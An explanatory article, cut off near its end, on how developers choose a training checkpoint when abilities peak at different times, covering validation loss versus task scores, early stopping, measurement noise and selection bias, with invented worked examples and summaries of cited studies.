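# Choosing a training checkpoint when abilities peak at different times

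## Checkpoints, validation scores and how one checkpoint is chosen

Training a large AI model can take weeks or months, and the developer saves copies of the model along the way. Each copy is called a checkpoint (AI companies often say "snapshot") and records the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, at one step of training. The developer usually keeps one checkpoint. Choosing it is called checkpoint selection, and the choice is often based on a single general score, such as an average over several benchmarks (standard tests with known answers). But a model's abilities may not all improve at the same time. Its mathematics may still be getting better when its handling of long documents has started to get worse. The same could be true of abilities that nobody wants in a public model, such as knowledge useful for building weapons, although researchers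 have much more evidence about ordinary abilities than about dangerous ones.

### What a training run leaves behind

At each training step, a program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error in its outputs and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. A training run is a continuous series of these steps, together with the ordered checkpoints it produces.

Training runs vary widely in size. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, describe a run of more than a million steps for their model Soofi S. Most of those steps used about 25 million tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied runs of 249 to 756 steps. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and one at the end, giving them 10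 to 31 candidates per run. People often measure small runs in epochs instead of steps. An epoch is one full pass through the training data.

Developers can choose how often to save a checkpoint. Hugging Face's Transformers library, a common tool for training models, saves one every 500 steps by default, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. Besides the weights, a checkpoint can hold the internal state of the training program, which a developer needs to resume an interrupted run exactly. Checkpoints take up a lot of disk space, so the library has an option that deletes all but the most recent few. Hugging Face's *Trainer features* describes another option that keeps only the best checkpoint by one chosen measure. This saves space, but a developer who later becomes interested in a different ability will have no other checkpoints to test.

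Developers train a language model in several runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the process into two stages. In pretraining, the first and longest, the model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples. This produces a "base model", which post-training then shapes for use. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, for instance questions paired with good answers. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. They therefore choose a checkpoint more than once, and a later stage starts from the checkpoint they kept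 from an earlier one.

### Training, validation and test sets

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, reserve the training set for adjusting the weights, the validation set for choosing a checkpoint, and the test set for evaluating the chosen checkpoint. A developer needs the test set because the checkpoint that scores highest among many on the validation set has usually had some luck on those questions, so its validation score is slightly too high.

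It is hard to keep test questions out of training data. Droste and colleagues wanted to train on paraphrased questions from 25 standard benchmarks, using only the portions reserved for training. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, has no such portion. Its publishers released the entire test under the label "train", and the team's software selected data by label, so it included the test. Outsiders spotted the mistake after release. Over the later part of pretraining, scores on GPQA's hardest subset had risen gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, a gain similar to those on other benchmarks, so nobody watching the checkpoints could have told leaked answers from real learning. The team has since removed GPQA from its results.

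### Validation loss and perplexity

The most common general score needs no exam questions at all. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a developer can run it over held-out text (text kept out of training) and record how much probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Validation loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1, …, N

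Here N is the number of tokens in the held-out text, xᵢ is the i-th of them, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to that token after reading the ones before it. A token that the model was certain of adds nothing to the sum, and one that it thought very unlikely adds a lot. Lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

perplexity = exp(L)

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, 1.39, is the loss, and the exponential of the loss, 4, is the perplexity. The model was about as unsure as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens each time. Perplexity rises with loss, so the two rank a run's checkpoints in the same order, as Chang and colleagues note, and only one of them is needed to compare checkpoints.

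How the average is calculated can matter. In fine-tuning, Chang and colleagues count only the tokens in the answer, not the question. They divide by the total number of answer tokens across all examples, so long answers weigh more than short ones. Droste and colleagues use a variant called bits per byte, which divides by the length of the text in bytes so that they can compare models that split text into tokens differently.

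### Capability and propensity

Benchmarks are supposed to measure capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition of capability, under which a system can do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". It distinguishes having a capability from showing it on a given occasion. A model's score can fall far below its capability. Soofi S, for example, first scored 9.8% on a set of competition-style mathematics problems because the test software cut off long solutions before they reached an answer. After Droste and colleagues fixed the settings, it scored 79.4%.

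Propensity is what a model tends to do unprompted. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates it with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 has the highest average payout, at $15, compared with $10 and $5 for the other two. A model may be able to work this out and still take the $10 because it tends to be cautious. Tendencies to deceive or to refuse requests are also propensities, and they have more serious consequences. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI requires developers to examine propensities as well as capabilities when they look for sources of risk.

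A "peak" is hard to define for a propensity, because an assistant can be too cautious or too bold for a task. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides scales from −3 to +3 for 28 propensities, and a test item has a range of suitable levels that can have a floor, a ceiling or both. The definitions below assume an ability like mathematical skill, where users want more.

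### Choosing after the run, or while it is going on

Write S(t) for the general score of the t-th checkpoint in a run of n checkpoints, arranged so that higher is better (for a loss, flip the sign). A selection rule is a procedure that takes the scores of all the checkpoints and returns the one to keep. The standard rule returns the checkpoint with the best general score:

t* = argmax S(t), over t = 1, …, n

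When the developer lets the run finish and only then applies the rule, Apicella and colleagues speak of post-hoc selection. The main alternative, early stopping, applies the rule while training is still going on. The usual version has a setting called patience, a number of epochs T. After each epoch the training program computes the score on the validation set. If T epochs in a row have gone by without a new best (an equal score does not count), training ends, and the developer keeps the best checkpoint so far. Formally, training stops at the first t for which

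S(t − T) ≥ max{S(t − T + 1), …, S(t)}

or at t = n if that never happens, and the argmax then runs only over the checkpoints up to the stop. With T equal to the full length of the run, training never stops early and the two procedures coincide.

When patience is shorter than the full run, the validation score determines which checkpoints exist as well as how they rank. A developer who changes their mind about what to value can re-rank the checkpoints saved from a full run, but after an early stop there are no later checkpoints to consider. In their experiments on tabular data, Apicella and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 epochs with a patience of 20, so 20 epochs without improvement could have cut off nearly the whole run. They found that the scores that work best for choosing a checkpoint after training are often not the ones that work best for early stopping.

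Software does not always follow the textbook version. The *EarlyStopping* documentation page for Keras, a popular machine-learning library, lists validation loss as the default score and zero as the default patience. Unless the user turns on another option, Keras keeps the weights from the last step of training rather than the best ones, so after an early stop it keeps a checkpoint that had just failed to improve.

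### The usual defaults

Keeping the final checkpoint requires no decision, and it tends to be the default in training tools. Hugging Face's library, for example, doesn't test the model during training or load the best checkpoint at the end unless the user turns those options on. If the user asks for the best checkpoint without naming a measure, the library selects the one with the lowest loss.

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss also takes little compute. Some teams avoid this because the checkpoint with the lowest loss may not be the one that performs the task best. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports choosing by success on held-out tasks for this reason. Other teams choose the checkpoint with the best benchmark average. *X-AuT* (2026) chose its speech-recognition checkpoint by the equal-weight average of five error rates, with frequent checks on at most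 25 recordings per benchmark. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) tracks an unweighted average of 12 benchmarks through pretraining, but the base model used for post-training was made by averaging the weights of several checkpoints.

Choosing a checkpoint also involves judgement. Near the end of the Soofi S run, Droste and colleagues trained for a last 11,920 steps while shrinking the size of the corrections to zero. They saw no clear benefit, so they decided not to release those checkpoints and kept step 1,056,000 of 1,067,920. They also compared it with a set of merges on four aggregate scores, two for English and two for German, and averaged each candidate's rank over the four. The best merge had an average rank of 3.00, and the checkpoint they kept had 9.25. They kept it anyway because the merge raised German accuracy from 80.10% to 80.34% but lowered English accuracy from 77.39% to 77.28%. These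 differences are tiny, so preferring the simpler, unmerged checkpoint seems reasonable.

The choice of checkpoint can matter more than this. Across 75 fine-tuning runs, Chang and colleagues found a median gap of 3.5 percentage points between a run's best and worst checkpoints, though some of that will be measurement noise.

### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. A training run produces five checkpoints, A to E, in that order. The developer scores each on mathematics, long documents and coding, and averages the three scores. The developer also tests each checkpoint for dangerous knowledge but leaves that score out of the average.

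| Checkpoint | Maths | Long documents | Coding | Equal average | Average with long documents counted twice | Dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 62 | 30 | 44.0 | 48.5 | 20 |
| B | 52 | 68 | 38 | 52.7 | 56.5 | 34 |
| C | 58 | 66 | 45 | 56.3 | 58.75 | 41 |
| D | 60 | 61 | 50 | 57.0 | 58.0 | 33 |
| E | 59 | 55 | 54 | 56.0 | 55.75 | 28 |

The equal average picks D, with 57.0. To see what that choice costs, take each ability's shortfall, which is its best score anywhere in the run minus its score at the selected checkpoint:

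shortfall = max over t of a(t) − a(t*)

where a(t) is the score for that ability at checkpoint t. At D the shortfall is 0 for mathematics, 7 for long documents (68 − 61) and 4 for coding (54 − 50). Apicella and colleagues use a close relative, measured on the test set, that divides the difference by the best score; on that scale long documents lose about 10% and coding about 7%. No checkpoint in the table has a shortfall of zero throughout. A developer who simply keeps the final checkpoint gets E, the best at coding and the worst at long documents.

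Now suppose that the customers are mostly lawyers with long contracts, and the developer counts long documents twice. C wins, with a weighted average of 58.75 against 58.0 for D. C would win with any weight above 1.4 on long documents. If that weight is w and the other skills each have weight 1, C's weighted total is 103 + 66w and D's is 110 + 61w.

The dangerous-knowledge score also peaks at C. Suppose the developer runs this test only on the release candidate, the checkpoint it intends to release, and a score of 40 or more sets off an alarm and calls for stronger safeguards. With equal weights, the candidate is D, which scores 33 and doesn't set off the alarm. With long documents at double weight, the candidate is C, which scores 41 and does. The training run, test and threshold are the same in both cases. Only the weight on a harmless skill differs, and the developer probably set that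 weight without considering weapons.

The test in the first case worked. D does score lower than C, and if D is the only model anyone uses, 33 is the right number to look at. But D's score is little guide to the run as a whole, whose highest dangerous score is 8 points higher, and it doesn't apply if the developer changes the weighting a month later and ships C instead. Under equal weights, D leads C by less than a point, and ordinary measurement error could reverse that.

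Early stopping would change the outcome again. If the developer monitors only the long-document score, with a patience of one checkpoint, training ends at C, where the score drops from 68 to 66, and D and E are never produced. The textbook procedure then returns to B, which scores 34 on dangerous knowledge, while Keras' default keeps C, the last checkpoint trained.

The example is simplified, but developers do face this conflict. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a Japanese language model to handle longer texts. The developers saved a checkpoint every 0.25 billion tokens and scored each one on looking up entries in a long phone book and on general Japanese writing. They wanted better lookup without worse writing, so they chose the checkpoint they thought balanced the two.

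### When there is nothing to trade off

The choice is easy when all abilities peak at the same step, or when all are still rising as the run ends. One checkpoint is then the best at everything, so every shortfall is zero and any average with positive weights will select it. If the dangerous ability follows the same pattern, the checkpoint that the developer tests is also the most dangerous of the run.

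Choosing a checkpoint close to the best one also does little harm. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) compares accuracy at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss against the best accuracy in the run. The average gap was only 0.6% for models trained on two languages, so choosing by loss would have lowered accuracy very little, but it was 2.1% for models trained on Arabic alone. In the invented run, all four scores are still rising at B, so a developer who stopped there would have had an easy choice. But the model would have been 8 points below the run's later best in mathematics and 16 points below in coding.

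## Why validation loss and task performance favour different checkpoints

Validation loss and task scores can favour different checkpoints even when the developer cares about only one task. In fine-tuning, loss often reaches its lowest point early, but the model keeps improving at the task for some time afterwards. This is partly because the penalty for a single bad prediction has no upper limit, so a few bad predictions can outweigh many good ones. Another reason is that loss measures how well a model predicts text that somebody else wrote, while most tasks depend on what the model itself writes or does.

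### How a few confident mistakes raise the loss

Suppose a model answers five yes-or-no questions by giving whichever answer it assigns the higher probability. The table uses invented numbers to show the probability it assigns to the right answer at two checkpoints, and the resulting loss.

| Question | Earlier checkpoint: probability | Loss | Later checkpoint: probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
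| 1 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Result | 2 of 5 correct | 0.71 on average | 4 of 5 correct | 1.05 on average |

The later checkpoint gets twice as many answers right, but its loss is about 50% higher. Nearly all of the later checkpoint's loss comes from question 5. Both checkpoints get that question wrong, so it makes no difference to accuracy, but the model has become almost certain of a wrong answer it only leaned towards before. On the other four questions, the average loss falls from 0.65 to 0.16.

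Apicella and colleagues cite earlier work in which validation loss rose while accuracy held steady or improved, because a small group of examples had extremely large losses. *TrialJev* (2026), which trains models to judge whether patients qualify for clinical trials, reports a similar mismatch in a 0.8-billion-parameter model. The checkpoints with the lowest loss scored 0.67 to 0.72, about the same as giving both answers equal probability (ln 2, or 0.693). In some of those runs, accuracy later rose to 65–67%.

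On multiple-choice tests, a model can get worse at predicting every option and still get better at telling right options from wrong ones. Suppose the negative log-probability of the right option rises from 2.0 to 2.5, and that of the wrong option from 2.2 to 3.5. The model now gives both options a lower probability, but its margin in favour of the right one has grown from 0.2 to 1.0. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) tracked these quantities in a language model with a billion parameters, trained for 64 passes over the same 1.5 billion tokens. After the validation loss began to rise, the negative log-probabilities of right and wrong options both rose, and the gap between them kept widening. The paper suggests that repetition made the model overconfident about some stretches of text. This is plausible, but the paper did not test it directly.

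The extra loss can do harm when people use the model's probabilities as well as its verdicts. For a doctor reading those probabilities, a wrong answer given with 99% confidence is much worse than one given with 60%. *TrialJev* re-evaluated one run of a larger model at step 400 instead of step 200, where the loss was lowest. The calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was three times as high at step 400 (0.079 against 0.026). A developer who needs trustworthy probabilities therefore has good reason to consider the loss.

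### Capping the penalty, and using the score to stop training

One way to keep a single mistake from dominating the average is to limit how much it can cost. C-Loss, one of the losses that Apicella and colleagues studied, does this. With their settings, a simplified version for a right answer with probability p is

C-Loss = 1 − exp(−2(1 − p)²)

which can never exceed 1. On the five invented questions its average falls from 0.39 to 0.21, so it ranks the later checkpoint first, as accuracy does.

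Apicella and colleagues trained classifiers with three losses: cross-entropy (the average negative log-probability used so far), C-Loss, and PolyLoss, which adds a small penalty to cross-entropy. They selected checkpoints by each loss on the validation set, and also by the target metric, the measure they cared about: accuracy, macro-F1 (which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones) or the Matthews correlation coefficient (which measures how closely predicted and true classes agree). They used small networks on 26 tabular datasets and ResNet-50, a standard deep network, on two image datasets.

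For each choice, they computed the shortfall on the test set as a share of the run's best score, and they reported the 95th percentile, which only the worst 5% of cases exceed. On images, with cross-entropy training and accuracy as the target, this figure was 18.3% when they selected by cross-entropy, 1.6% by C-Loss and 1.8% by accuracy itself. That fits the idea that capping the penalty helps. But on the tabular data, with the same training loss and target, C-Loss did worst of the four criteria at 19.3%, compared with 12.5% for cross-entropy. Although no criterion was best in every setting, selecting by the target metric was most often the best choice when training ran to the end.

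The ranking changed when the same score also decided when to stop. These are the bad-case shortfalls for tabular data, with cross-entropy training and macro-F1 as the target:

| Score used to choose | Full run, then choose | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 17.1% | 43.4% |
| C-Loss | 21.8% | 38.7% |
| PolyLoss | 31.2% | 33.7% |
| Cross-entropy | 31.2% | 33.5% |

Macro-F1 is the best score for selecting a checkpoint after a full run but the worst with early stopping. This is probably because it changes only when the model changes its answer on some example, so it can stay flat for 20 epochs, the patience in these experiments, and end training while the underlying probabilities are still improving. Cross-entropy reflects those small improvements, so training continues. The largest difference was on images with C-Loss training, where selecting by macro-F1 gave a bad-case shortfall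 of 3.7% after a full run and 97.2% with early stopping. When models were judged by macro-F1 or the Matthews coefficient on tabular data, the safest score for early stopping was the loss function used in training.

These experiments included no language models, so the percentages may not apply to them. But a developer can probably still monitor a loss to decide when to stop training, and use a task score to choose among the saved checkpoints.

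### Predicting a reference answer and writing one

Language models add a difficulty that classifiers do not have, because their answers are many tokens long. The loss is computed with teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, even where it would have written something else. In use, the model has to continue from its own output. If it writes 17 where a calculation needs 71, everything after that may be wrong, but in the loss the slip counts as one poorly predicted token among hundreds.

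A model can also answer correctly despite a high loss. If the reference answer is "The total comes to 42" and the model would write "42 altogether", its loss may be high on several tokens even though its answer is right, because loss gives the wording as much weight as the number. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* proposes that overconfidence about unimportant tokens does little harm to task performance. This would explain why, in its code generation experiments, validation loss began rising early but benchmark scores usually fell only later.

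*Paritok-4B* (2026) shows the problem in a model that shortens the text a coding agent reads. The developers trained it to imitate a larger "teacher" model, so the loss measured agreement with the teacher's one shortened version of each text, not usefulness to the agent. Of the last five checkpoints, the final one matched the teacher's wording best but shortened the text least, with a compression rate of 0.250 (lower is better) against 0.221 to 0.236 for the other four. The developers also tried the strongest candidates on real traffic before releasing the checkpoint from step 2,000. They acknowledge that their published numbers favour step 2,200.

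In *INSTRUCT-SKILLMIX*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on a few thousand synthetic questions and answers. They noted that work from 2022 and 2023 had already found validation loss to be a poor guide to the best checkpoint. In one of their runs, with the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, the loss was lowest at epoch 2. That checkpoint had a win rate of 16.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges whether an answer beats a reference model's answer. When they instead selected by win rate on 100 held-out questions, they chose epoch 11, which scored 29.77%. A hundred questions is a small sample, but they were separate from the benchmark questions, so luck in the selection can't easily explain the 13-point gap.

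### When an agent's mistakes compound

An agent works in turns, for example by searching for something, reading the result and deciding what to do next, so an early mistake changes the situation it faces later. If a task takes 20 steps and each succeeds independently 98% of the time, the agent completes 67% of tasks. At 95% per step, it completes only 36%. Real agents can sometimes recover from a mistake, which makes recovery an important skill. But the loss on a teacher's demonstrations measures little of it, because the demonstrations contain the situations the teacher reached rather than those the student's mistakes lead to.

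*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* measured the effect in a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with at most five turns per question. The researchers computed each checkpoint's loss on teacher demonstrations for 818 held-out tasks and had it attempt 3,000 other questions. Loss was lowest at the first epoch in 10 of the 11 runs with a recorded loss curve, while the best task score came at the third epoch or later in all 11. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have given a task score 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points below the run's best, with a median gap of 3.9.

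In the run with the largest gap, the success rate rose from 45.4% at epoch 1 to 51.7% at epoch 3, then stayed between 51.1% and 52.1% until epoch 7. Each score has a margin of error of nearly two points, so the differences between the later epochs could be noise. But the first epoch was too early, since it had the lowest task score in every run.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a less clear pattern in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images using search tools, and shortened the demonstrations in several ways. One recipe removed dead ends, such as failed searches. Two others also merged parallel steps, one under a strict rule and the other under a looser one, and had a language model rewrite the merged reasoning. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks.

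| Step | Dead ends removed | Strict merging | Looser merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 47.91% | 47.73% | 46.57% |
| 600 | 50.04% | 47.68% | 46.90% |
| 800 | 46.45% | 47.89% | 47.22% |
| 1396 (final) | 45.11% | 48.10% | 47.55% |

For all three recipes, the loss was lowest near step 600 and then rose by about 15%. Choosing by loss would have found the best tested checkpoint for the first recipe. For the other two, it would have picked checkpoints that scored only 0.4 and 0.7 points below the best. The benchmarks have 171 to 330 questions each, which gives the average a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, so scores for these two merged recipes may simply have levelled off. The first recipe's fall of almost five points is harder to attribute to noise, though its peak is probably slightly too high because Chen and colleagues chose the checkpoint on the same benchmarks they reported. Scores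 clearly declined under one recipe but not under the others, even though the loss curves were nearly identical.

### The case for choosing by loss

Validation loss takes much less compute to measure than task performance, because it needs only a single pass over held-out text, whereas an agent has to work through whole tasks. Chen and colleagues recorded the loss every 200 steps but could test only four checkpoints per recipe on the benchmarks.

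Validation loss also tends to be less noisy than task accuracy, because every token contributes a graded score, while a test question is usually either right or wrong. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses loss as its main measure because scores on individual tasks varied a lot in its 150-million-parameter models. Every model with a lower loss than the baseline also had a higher average accuracy, although the two measures did not rank the models in exactly the same order.

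Finally, choosing a checkpoint by loss doesn't require the developer to pick a task in advance. This is useful in pretraining, when nobody knows everything the model will be used for, though loss may be a poor guide to which checkpoint will respond best to later training. The small accuracy gaps in *Mix, Don't Tune* also suggest that in some pretraining runs the lowest-loss checkpoint is nearly as accurate as the best one. Accuracy peaked after the lowest-loss checkpoint 84% of the time in the single-language runs, but at or before it 87% of the time in the bilingual runs, so developers can't correct for the mismatch by always training a bit longer.

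These advantages weaken in fine-tuning, where validation sets are often small and developers usually know what the model is for. *TrialJev* used a validation set of only 15 patients, and in one run the loss fluctuated between 0.54 and 1.04 from checkpoint to checkpoint.

Developers who select checkpoints by loss still have to decide how to weight different abilities. *AutoMixAlign* (2025), which trains models on several tasks at once, selects checkpoints by accuracy because losses on different tasks can have different scales. If one task's loss is always larger, changes in that loss can dominate the average, even if the developer cares just as much about the other tasks.

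## Telling a real peak from measurement noise

The top checkpoint's score probably reflects measurement noise as well as ability, whatever metric a developer uses. When checkpoints differ only slightly in ability, noise alone can produce the peak.

### Why the best of ten scores is too high

Suppose a checkpoint would answer 60% of all possible questions of some kind correctly, and the developer tests it on 300 of them. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is

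SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/300) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. A score of 57% or 63% would be unremarkable. Now suppose a run has ten checkpoints that are all equally good. If their errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would be 1.54 standard errors above the truth on average, or about 4.4 points. The developer would see a peak of about 64% in a run where nothing had changed. The multiplier grows slowly with the number of candidates. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

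In practice the errors are not independent, because all the checkpoints usually answer the same questions. If those 300 questions happen to be easy, every score goes up together, and the ranking and the gaps between checkpoints don't change. Only the part of the error that differs between checkpoints can create a false peak. If three-quarters of the error variance is shared, the remaining part has a standard error of 1.4 points, and the best of ten checkpoints looks about 2.2 points better than it is.

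When a developer compares two checkpoints, the questions that both get right or both get wrong likewise cancel out. If exactly one of the two is right on 10% of the 300 questions, and they have similar accuracy, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.10/300), or 1.8 percentage points. It would be 4.0 points if their errors were independent.

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured how much picking the candidate with the best test score inflates that score in software that searches for the best model for a table of data. The inflation was at most 0.27 points, about a fifth of what they had predicted from each candidate's separate standard error. They attribute the difference to the candidates being scored on the same test rows. Their prediction also used an approximation, √(2 ln K) for K candidates, that is too high when K is small, giving 1.67 instead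 of 1.03 for four candidates.

Real differences between the candidates reduce the bias too. In the model used by Hu and Tang, true quality varies between candidates with standard deviation s, and the individual error has standard deviation e. The best-scoring candidate then looks too good by an average of

κ · e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ is the multiplier above. If s is zero, this is simply κe. If s and e are both 1.4 points and there are ten candidates, the winner appears to lead the average candidate by about 3 points, and half of that lead is real. This is only a rough guide for checkpoints, because the model treats candidates as separate draws and neighbouring checkpoints tend to be alike.

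Hu and Tang tested the model on systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the best version. When they selected the winner using 16 questions, its lead over the average candidate on other questions was only 1% to 51% of its measured lead. Larger tests reduce this bias. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows that the bias builds up while candidates are close and becomes negligible once one has pulled ahead. Late in a training run, though, several checkpoints may be nearly tied.

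### How much a developer gains by choosing

Chang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about checkpoints. Their 75 fine-tuning runs covered 24 configurations (combinations of model, task and training setup), most of them repeated with three random seeds, which determine random choices such as the order of the training data. The models had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and most of the runs trained them on mathematics.

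Across the runs' 1,038 checkpoints, noise could account for much of the 3.5-point median gap between a run's best and worst scores. The best and worst scores of ten equally good checkpoints differ on average by 3.1 times the standard deviation of the error specific to each checkpoint. If accuracy is near 50% and the checkpoints share three-quarters of their error variance, this average difference is 3.4 points on a 500-question test and 2.1 points on a 1,319-question test, the sizes of the two mathematics tests used. A wide gap therefore doesn't mean that a developer can find a better checkpoint.

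Chang and colleagues separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Does a larger validation set lead to a better choice?
- Does choosing by task performance beat choosing by validation loss?
- Does it beat keeping the final checkpoint?

Checkpoints were chosen on validation questions and scored on separate test questions. The choice was repeated with 32, 64, 128 and 256 validation questions and with the full set, and the results were averaged over 200 random orderings.

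They also tried a rule that needs no answer key, called checkpoint agreement. Every checkpoint answers every question, and the most common answer is treated as the reference:

agreement of checkpoint t = share of questions on which t gives the most common answer

If five checkpoints answer a question with 42, 42, 17, 42 and 40, the three that answered 42 each get a point. The rule keeps the checkpoint with the most points. This works when right answers match and wrong answers vary, but it fails when most checkpoints make the same mistake. It is also bad at finding a short peak. If only one checkpoint in ten can solve a certain kind of problem, its correct answers to those problems earn no points when the others agree on a wrong answer.

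The table gives the average gains in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. Chang and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling whole configurations.

| Runs | Chosen by | Full validation set instead of 32 questions | Compared with lowest loss | Compared with final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mathematics runs | Accuracy | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
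| 60 mathematics runs | Agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| 12 new commonsense runs | Accuracy | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| 12 new commonsense runs | Agreement | +0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
| 12 mathematics runs, larger validation set | Accuracy | +0.40 (0.06 to 0.66) | +0.45 (−0.10 to 1.00) | +0.35 (−0.36 to 1.34) |
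| 12 mathematics runs, larger validation set | Agreement | +0.10 (−0.29 to 0.31) | +0.14 (−0.94 to 0.80) | +0.03 (−0.28 to 0.39) |

In the 60 mathematics runs, choosing a checkpoint by accuracy worked better than choosing by loss, and using more questions helped, but neither improved on keeping the final checkpoint. Choosing by accuracy on 32 questions gave a checkpoint that was on average 0.31 points worse than the final one. With the full set of about 300 questions, it matched the final checkpoint. Choosing by loss was 0.70 points worse than keeping the final checkpoint, so a rule that beat it by 0.71 points would improve on the final checkpoint by only 0.01 points.

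It is unclear whether choosing a checkpoint by accuracy is better or worse on average than using the final one, because the interval runs from a loss of about a third of a point to a gain of about the same size. Choosing by accuracy beat the final checkpoint in 9 of the 19 configurations and did worse in 10. Still, for short fine-tuning runs like these, a developer who just uses the final checkpoint probably loses little on average. The final checkpoint may have benefited from the training schedule, which steadily shrank the weight updates towards the end, so runs without that schedule could turn out differently.

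The commonsense replication is the strongest part of the study. Chang and colleagues fixed the procedure before training the 12 new models and chose the checkpoints before looking at any of the 4,000 test questions. The pattern was the same as in mathematics. But those runs cover only four configurations, so the intervals are based on a narrow sample.

### Splitting a test in half

A developer who has only one test can check for inflated gains by splitting it. Chang and colleagues divided each test into two random halves, picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both. They did this 200 times for each of the original 75 runs. The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points (0.92 to 1.80) on the half used for choosing. It led by 0.05 points (−0.22 to 0.34) on the other half, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from using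 the same questions to choose the checkpoint and measure its lead.

Checkpoint agreement had the same problem to a lesser degree, gaining 0.28 points on the half used for choosing and losing 0.03 on the other. It adapts to the particular questions even though it doesn't use the correct answers.

An earlier checkpoint may really have been better in some individual runs, even if the average doesn't show it. Using only half the test also makes each choice noisier, so a developer with the whole test might choose somewhat better.

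These results come from different sets of runs. The split-half test used the original 75. The direct comparison of selection rules used 81, including two added configurations. In that comparison, choosing by accuracy scored 0.74 points higher than choosing by loss and 0.01 points lower than using the final checkpoint. The analysis of validation-set size used the 60 mathematics runs with complete records for every question, and the test with a larger mathematics validation set reused 12 existing runs. Only the commonsense replication used newly trained models. Because the other sets overlap, agreement among their results is weaker confirmation than agreement among independent runs would be.

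### Noise in the weights and noise in the test

Adding questions makes a test more precise, but it can't remove every fluctuation in the scores. Each training step moves the weights in a direction that depends partly on the latest batch of examples, so a checkpoint may be slightly better or worse than is typical for that stage of training. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this noise in the weights from noise in the test, such as the randomness of sampling one answer from the many a model could give.

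A checkpoint that is better than its neighbours because its last few training steps happened to help is still a better model. It will do well on new questions, and the developer may reasonably keep it. But its score is poor evidence that the ability peaks at that stage of training, because another run might not peak there.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured these fluctuations over the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied within a range of 1.7 points. On BoolQ, a test of yes-no questions, they found that the statistical error from the questions was low but scores still varied a lot between checkpoints, so adding more questions would do little to reduce the variation. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025)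 found that both overall scores and results on individual examples fluctuate during training.

To reduce noise in the weights, Wang and colleagues average the weights of several recent checkpoints and test the resulting merged model. Training continues from the unmerged checkpoint, so the merged one serves only as a measuring tool. If the weight noise in N checkpoints has the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, merging them multiplies that variance by

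(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

Averaging five independent checkpoints cuts the variance to a fifth. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the variance falls only to three-fifths. Wang and colleagues argue that their checkpoints are billions of tokens apart, far enough to be nearly independent. That argument would be weaker for fine-tuning checkpoints saved 25 steps apart.

For noise in the test, they sample 16 answers to each mathematics or coding problem and estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct:

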